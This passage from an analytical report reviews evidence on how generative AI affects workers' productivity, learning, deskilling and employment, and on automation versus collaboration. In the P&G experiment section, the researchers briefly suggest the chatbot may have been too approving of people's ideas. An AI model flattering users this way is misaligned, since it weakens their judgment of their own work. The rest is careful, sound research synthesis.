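where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems worker i solved per hour in month t. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ absorbs how good the worker is in general, and $X_{it}$ accounts for time in the job. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the worker has the tool, so β is the tool's effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Without the term for each worker's general ability, the estimated gain was 24%, partly because the workers who got the tool were already better than the others. With that term and the adjustment for experience, it was 15%.

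| Measure | Average before the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats solved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |

The average worker became faster, partly by handling more chats at once, and the quality of the work stayed about the same. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

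The most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These workers may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's service workers, also found signs that AI can disrupt how the best performers work.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, this tool levels expertise. It also comes close to what Brynjolfsson warned about in *The Turing Trap*, because it turns the best workers' know-how into software that their employer can use without them. The researchers had no data on wages, so they can't say whether those workers lost bargaining power. Top performers followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, and the researchers see a problem for the company if these workers stop inventing their own solutions, because later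 versions of the system will have less to learn from. The tool had not got worse by the end of the study.

The AI firm's software occasionally crashed, which let the researchers test whether workers had gained skill or merely come to rely on the suggestions. During outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before the workers had the tool. After one month with the tool, workers were hardly faster during outages than they had been before getting it, but after three months they were faster.

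This improvement appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think those workers learned by trying a reply and seeing how the customer reacted. Outages were rare, though, and the chats that arrived during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, so workers may have become quicker without getting better at solving problems.

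The lack of a comparison with AI alone matters little for 2020, when the system offered no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, but more for a company choosing a system now, because AI agents can handle many chats from start to finish.

### One person with AI, or two people

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether AI could stand in for a human colleague at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They asked 791 employees to spend a day in 2024 developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

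| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person alone (standard deviations) | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

In one experiment, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A manager aiming for efficiency could take this as a reason to halve the team, even though the tool was collaborative. Giving AI to a pair improved its performance by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Pairs with AI produced more top proposals than individuals without AI, but the experiment was too small to show that they produced more than pairs without it.

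The experts do not seem to have been rewarding length, although the proposals written with AI ran to nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 for those written without it. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, and AI users' ideas were already better before they wrote them up.

AI also helped people work outside their specialism. Without AI, researchers suggested technical ideas and commercial staff suggested commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained about a third of a standard deviation from working alone with AI, while joining a human colleague made no clear difference to them.

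However, people seem to have become worse at judging the ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users' final proposals were still better because their ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been too approving, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't come up with them alone.

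Many employees in the experiment kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal. The experiment included no proposals written by the AI alone, so we don't know whether the employees improved on what it would have written. A company might get the best result by having AI generate ideas and two people choose between them, but the experiment didn't test this.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI a more active role. They recruited 2,234 people online to make advertisements for a think tank's report, and paired each with another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Both partners could chat, write text and choose or generate pictures in a shared workspace. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, but nearly all of those with an AI worked it out.

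In 40 minutes, people with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. A pair of people therefore produced about a third more ads than one person with AI, but used twice as much labour. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more similar to one another.

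The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people spent reading the report. The AI teams therefore worked faster, but their ads were not clearly better. Extra ads are also less useful if they resemble one another, because a company usually makes many ads to find one that stands out.

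Nobody in this experiment worked alone, so it is hard to tell what the AI contributed. Part of the 50% may come from the time human pairs spent agreeing with each other. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad, so an AI-only condition would have required little more than letting it submit ads. Participants left 58% of the text to the AI, and those who left more to it got better text. This is only a correlation, but it raises the question of how good the ads would have been if the AI had written all the text.

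In Ju and Aral's experiment, human pairs that had more friendly conversation produced more ads. People who sent an AI partner more messages about the task produced better ads, while those who sent it more friendly messages produced worse ones. Ju and Aral randomised only whether the partner was human or AI, not how people talked, so more skilled participants may simply have sent more messages about the task.

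### Experienced programmers

In the service centre, the newest workers gained the most. METR studied experienced workers instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

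METR's programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. This doesn't mean AI slowed down programmers in general at the time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI significantly shortened the time 96 Google engineers needed for a complex task. The researchers had set that task, whereas METR's programmers worked on code they already knew well, so AI had less to add.

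The slowdown is also less certain than the headline figure implies. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, used a method designed for small samples and got an interval for AI's effect from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. It also found that the typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%, because long tasks count for more in a total. Because programmers did each task only once, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

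These tools are now nearly two years old, and METR has had difficulty repeating the experiment with newer ones. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who returned from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

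METR regards even these estimates as unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If she submits only the first six, the study will measure a saving of 10%, although AI would save her 30% overall. METR therefore thinks the true effect is probably larger than its estimates.

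Agents also make it harder to measure the time spent on a task, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running. The hours they recorded then depended on how they divided their attention. METR is considering other study designs, including one that assigns each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none.

Neither study settles whether AI improved the code. In the first, programmers averaged 14.9 minutes on fixes after review when AI was allowed and 9.7 when it wasn't, but *Counting the Bandages* shows that chance could explain the difference. In the second, some programmers told METR that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

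### A tool that supplies a missing ability

The chatbot that turned Chinese couriers' typed messages into speech is a clearer success. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compares how deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers' performance changed after the platform introduced the tool with how other couriers' performance changed over the same period. Before they had the tool, the deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers were 8% more likely than others to deliver late and 37% more likely to get a bad rating, according to AEI's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*.

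The workers became faster with the tool, especially at the parts of the job that involve customers, which suggests that the tool caused the improvement. They also received far fewer bad reviews, worked more and were less likely to quit. Chen and colleagues report that the tool closed a third of the gap in hourly pay. AEI describes a larger change, from 8% to 3%.

The tool made the couriers' work faster and better. But it did not improve their ability to work without it, so a courier who moved to a platform without the tool would face the old disadvantage again. This is less worrying than a loss of skill, because the tool does something that practice could not have taught them. The lack of an autonomous alternative also matters less here, since replacing these workers would require a machine that could deliver food.

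### Hours that people say they save

Surveys can cover many more jobs than experiments, but they depend on people's own estimates. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they said they spent most of that time on more research.

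The scientists report that AI saves them seven hours a week, which is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. METR's programmers misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, more than twice that saving. The scientists were using newer tools, so their saving may well be real, but the seven-hour figure reflects how helpful AI feels to them.

Even if AI does save scientists time, their discoveries may not increase in proportion. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. Faster work at one stage had left more to do at the next, much as coding agents increased the code that firms wrote but not the software they shipped.

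OpenAI's usage data give some idea of how closely scientists supervise ChatGPT's work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, as Hayati and colleagues saw professionals do.

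The time that workers report saving with AI varies widely across the workforce. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours reported saved. Reported savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

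The survey's finding is compatible with the service-centre study, where the least skilled gained most. That study compared people who did the same job and had the same tool, while the survey compared people in different jobs, many of whom had no use for AI at work. AI can narrow the differences within an occupation while widening those between occupations.

### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that gives hints

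To test whether a tool's design affects learning, researchers have to change the design and keep the underlying model the same. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help.

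During practice, one group of pupils had only their notes and textbook. A second had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give the answer if asked. A third had a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints but not the answer. The table compares each AI group with the first group.

| Tool | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
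| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both tools improved pupils' practice work. A developer who measured only what pupils and AI achieved together would have counted both as successes and missed that the plain chatbot harmed learning. Pupils who used it did not think they had learned less.

The tutor prevented the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those with books. The difference between the tutor and the plain chatbot may not be due entirely to the tutor's hints, because teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The chatbot had to work the problems out and was right only about half the time. A current model would make far fewer errors, which might help pupils who read its explanations but would also make copying more tempting.

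Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

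Programmers who had the assistant write the code for them tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to score 65% or more. The researchers didn't assign people to these ways of working, so keener learners may have chosen to ask more questions. Still, as in the school, the people who learned most kept doing some of the thinking themselves.

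### Skills that people already have

Experienced people have less to learn but could lose skills they no longer practise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, but they still did some examinations without it. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after.

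In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have begun to depend on the AI to catch what they missed. But the comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Since the tool should have raised detection, the patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The study is a good reason to test for lost skill, but it is weak evidence of how much skill these doctors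 lost.

By contrast, the service workers who stayed quick when their AI failed seem to have learned from using it. The kind of work may partly explain the difference. The service workers had many similar conversations and could see how each customer reacted to a suggestion, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a single short session in which they could produce working code without noticing that they hadn't understood it. The studies also measured different things. A service worker can learn which questions and phrases end a chat quickly without understanding the software any better, and a quiz might have revealed that.

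Losing a skill matters more if the person will need it later. If AI can do a task reliably by itself, people may no longer need to know how. But Acemoglu and colleagues, in arguing for imperfect assistants, assume that a skilled person will catch the mistakes, and in Shen and Tamkin's quiz the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A company that relies on staff to check an AI system could test whether they still can by switching it off for a few hours each month and comparing their work with that of colleagues who never had it.

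## Where automation to cut costs has displaced workers

Workplace experiments follow people who have a job, so they miss anyone an employer let go or never hired. To study those people, economists use payroll records, job advertisements and national surveys. These sources cover millions of workers but contain little about which AI tools an employer bought and nothing about what the tools' developers optimised.

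### Cheap machines and so-so machines

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Pascual Restrepo set out a widely used way to account for the effects of automation in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it:

$$W = Y \times s$$

Automation lowers labour's share of income by displacing workers from tasks. But it also makes production cheaper, so people can afford more, including more of what workers still produce, and total output rises. If new tasks for people appear, they raise labour's share again. Whether workers as a group gain or lose depends on the relative sizes of these effects.

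Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the machine is only slightly better value than the workers it replaces. Such a machine displaces as many people as a far more productive one would, but saves too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu's usual examples are self-checkout tills and automated phone menus.

Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income, and machines take over tasks that earned them 5 of those 60 points. If total spending stays the same and each task keeps its share of it, output grows by a factor of

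$$\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{0.05}$$

where c is what the machine costs for each dollar of wages it replaces.

| | So-so machine (c = 95 cents) | Very cheap machine (c = 10 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share | 60% → 55% | 60% → 55% |
| Output | +0.3% | +12% |
| What all wages together can buy | −8% | +3% |
| The same, if new tasks restore 3 points of labour's share | −3% | +8% |

Without new tasks, workers as a group break even only if the machine costs about 18 cents for each dollar of wages it replaces. But a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to install a machine that saves even five cents on the dollar, because the workers bear the loss of wages.

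This complicates the case against efficiency objectives. Both machines displace the same people, but the more efficient one leaves workers as a group better off. So-so automation is a poor result even when the goal is efficiency, but a developer who measures only how much human involvement a system removes won't notice.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States from 1947 to 1987, displacement by automation reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement grew to 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. They could not observe the tasks directly, so they inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries. Anything else that lowered that share, such as firms gaining more power over wages, could therefore have been counted as automation.

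### Young workers on American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample is limited to firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4.

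The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

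The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations, not because they dismissed them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay barely changed by comparison, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

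Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes well for knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Experienced workers also know things they learned by practice. This explanation fits the data, but so do several others in which AI plays little part.

Weak employment among young workers may have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Some economists blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, and others blame the schooling that recent graduates missed. The researchers tested these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, in firms observed since 2018.

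| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| The occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| How often its job advertisements offer remote work | −15 |
| Its share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) had already argued that interest rates poorly explain the fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. However, the researchers' measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work. Over-hiring in technology can't account for the whole gap, because the gap stays nearly the same when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

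Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and none of the least exposed occupations employ many graduates. The data can't show whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is the better estimate. The adjusted figure is better if something other than AI hurt young graduates after the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted figure is better.

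Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, employment of young workers in them rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom explains 13 points of that fall but not the other 17.

The gap is much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from nearly 6 points behind to 1 point ahead. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The ADP figures are therefore decent evidence about larger firms that do office work, but a poor guide to the size of the effect across the economy.

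### Automated use and collaborative use

The result most relevant to a developer's choice of objective comes from combining these payrolls with the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Software reads samples of conversations, matches each to a task in a standard list of occupations, and classifies how the person and Claude divided the work. Anthropic classes a conversation as automation if the user delegates a task and takes the result, or only passes back error messages until it works, and as augmentation if the user collaborates with Claude by refining a draft together, asking it to explain something, or having it check work they did themselves.

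According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automated use of AI was one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank steadily with age. More collaborative use made no significant difference for young workers, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth 2.4 points higher. When the researchers repeated the analysis with newer usage data, the figure for automation was about 8 points, and the figure for older workers stayed the same.

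This is the pattern one would expect from Brynjolfsson's argument in *The Turing Trap*, and interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. But the comparison is between occupations, not tools, so the nature of the work could explain both the automated use and the fall in hiring. Workers would probably delegate short tasks with clear instructions, such as reformatting records, to any assistant, however collaborative its developers had made it, and employers might have been cutting jobs made up mostly of such tasks anyway.

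The labels also don't match the economic terms exactly. An experienced programmer who spends an afternoon improving code with Claude is collaborating with it, yet her employer may conclude that the team doesn't need a junior programmer. The index also can't show who is asking. When someone who would never have paid a translator asks Claude to translate a letter, the conversation still counts towards translators' tasks.

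The balance between automation and augmentation depends heavily on how people reach Claude. According to PPC Land, augmentation made up 53% of conversations in Claude's chat application in February 2026, compared with 52% in November 2025. Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude, with nobody typing the requests, and Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation in its September 2025 report. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a slight rise in augmentation in this business use too. PPC Land describes the matching fall in automation as sharp but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified, so it may not mean that businesses now involve people more.

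Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) offers better evidence about design. It rates each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided by itself, and compares the chat and office applications with Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers also use for other work. People who wanted a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office applications, but typically gave only one instruction in Claude Code. Across all conversations, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they did the same kinds of task. The gap was still 0.26 points when the products ran the same model, Sonnet.

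The product around a model therefore seems to influence how much people delegate, much as the harness changed agents' behaviour in RealCLI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason. Nobody has yet tested whether the type of tool affects hiring by giving similar employers either a delegating or a collaborative one and comparing whom they hire. Researchers can't use ADP's records to find out, because the firms are anonymous and there is no way to check which ones use AI at all.

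Claude's users do not generally see delegating work to it as a threat. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. Everyone surveyed used Claude regularly, so the results leave out workers whose employers had already replaced them with it.

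### Four kinds of work

Customer service is one of the occupations where Brynjolfsson and colleagues report substantial declines in employment for young workers. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, with some moving to other roles. American payroll data cover only some of these jobs, because companies often outsource customer service to countries such as the Philippines. The data also can't show whether the tools responsible were built to replace workers or to collaborate with them, because a company may need fewer workers after buying either kind.

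*Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code, which found that advertisements for entry-level software jobs fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped. Some of this would have happened without AI. A tax change in 2022 stopped American companies from deducting the whole cost of software development immediately, just as interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The gap across all occupations exposed to AI remains when programmers are excluded, but that doesn't show how much of the fall among programmers is due to AI.

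*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as agents did more of the work. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose as employees adopted new tools, and hiring managers began to give more weight to judgment and autonomy. Even staff outside technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which gives a company reason to prefer people who can tell quickly whether an agent's work is sound. These findings come from a single fast-growing company that also sells the agents.

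Translators faced good automation earlier than most workers. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Each additional percentage point of growth in Google Translate use was associated with about 0.7 points less growth in translator employment. They estimated that there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation. Most of this happened before ChatGPT, and payroll studies largely miss the workers affected because many translators are freelance.

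Design may have affected how translators fared, because the same technology can go into a program that gives the public a finished translation or one that gives a professional a draft to correct. The study measured only the public's use of finished translations, so it can't show whether translators would have done better if companies had built only programs for professionals. Agencies can reduce translators' income with either kind of program if they pay less for correcting a draft than for translating from scratch.

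For clerical work, the evidence on what AI can do is clearer than the evidence on jobs lost. Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data-entry keying, after accounting for how often it succeeds. In the ADP data, the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears in jobs that few graduates do, where it extends to workers aged up to 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects lawyers or engineers. In *Workforce in motion*, the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade, with the losses mainly in office support, retail and transport. That forecast covers all kinds of automation and other economic trends.

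### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

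White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report from the Burning Glass Institute, traces the gap to hiring and says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The title refers to the shrinking number of entry-level office jobs.

The 1.5 million figure depends on the trend line. The gap would disappear if white-collar jobs had been due, for any reason, to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before. The fall of 700,000 doesn't rely on a trend, but it began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies were making serious use of language models. AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may be prolonging it. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

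Their figures on entry-level jobs are more specific to AI, and smaller. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. A share that was normally 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Like the payroll study, this analysis compares industries by how much AI they use, and does not show whether the AI works alone or with people.

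The two sources appear to conflict on whether office employment is growing. This is partly because the ADP sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than the economy.

### Why totals can stay flat

Several studies have found no effect on employment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their hours and earnings. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found that chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and they ruled out average effects of more than 1%. Denmark's careful records make this stronger evidence than most American surveys, but the study covers workers who already had jobs, and chatbots that predate capable agents.

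*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations where people used Claude most, but real wage growth there was 6.7% lower after 2023. Wage growth was 24.3% lower for service workers and did not change significantly for the highest earners. It is hard to believe that AI caused the drop for service workers. Low-paid workers had received unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and because that surge ended as AI arrived, the slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The result also conflicts with the ADP data, in which employment changed but pay hardly did.

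Total employment can stay flat while a small group suffers a large loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even the whole 21-point difference in their employment growth equals only about 1% of the sample's jobs. A loss that small could easily go undetected in a study that pools all ages, and an economy can absorb it without any rise in layoffs.

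Employers' own accounts are similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their company's workforce and two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected a reduction within twelve months. These answers could overstate or understate AI's effect, because managers may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when they simply stop recruiting.

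### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known example of replacing service workers with AI. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month of use, and said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. Many of Klarna's agents worked for outsourcing companies, so most of any job losses would have been at those companies rather than at Klarna.

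In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It seems to have mistaken so-so automation for something better. Savings in wages show up in the accounts immediately, while customers who get worse answers may take months to leave. Some of the savings also come from shifting work to customers, who now spend more time trying to get help.

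In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced the number of calls. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged how much work remained, and reversed the cuts.

Neither case shows that companies in general are giving up on automation. Klarna changed what it expected from customer service but kept its chatbot, and later in 2025 it reported that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the company started recruiting again.

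## Whether the market builds too little collaborative AI, and what could change that

Klarna went back to recruiting service workers without anyone ordering it to. If collaborative tools make workers more productive, competition should correct such mistakes at other firms too, because firms would profit from buying the tools and developers from selling them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that pro-worker tools, which make human expertise more valuable, are arguably good for firms too. They therefore have to explain why firms would not choose these tools.

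Those who argue that the market builds too little collaborative AI also have to show that firms pass over collaborative tools, and they have little evidence for this. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and call their own assessment informal. A proper estimate would have to include the value of tools that nobody built. Usage figures don't settle the matter either. Claude's chat users collaborate with it about as often as they delegate, while businesses that connect their own software to it mostly automate.

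### Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere

Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 in any other job. Economists call the extra $7 a rent. If a machine can do her work for $24 an hour, her employer saves $3 an hour by replacing her, and she loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $24 and frees labour worth $20. Any machine that costs between $20 and $27 an hour would be profitable for the employer but wasteful for the economy.

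Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They found that automation had displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere, the same premium as in the example. Within the groups exposed to automation, it hurt wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where such premiums are likely. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, and that replacing the wrong workers cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

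The same motive could make a manager prefer an automating tool to a collaborative one. The table gives invented figures for an hour's work, excluding the cost of the tools.

| | Value of output | Worker's pay | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | $100 | $27 | $73 |
| Tool that helps the expert do more | $104 | $29 | $75 |
| Tool that lets a novice do the job | $98 | $20 | $78 |

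The company profits most from the tool that produces least. In *Study*, an MIT News article on the research, Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu as saying that many managers might happily accept 1% lower productivity in return for higher profits. Acemoglu and colleagues add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

This explanation can hold even if firms choose automation because it is more profitable. In the table, automation is more profitable only because the company keeps money that used to go to the worker. To distinguish such cases from those where automation really is better, researchers would have to compare output as well as profits.

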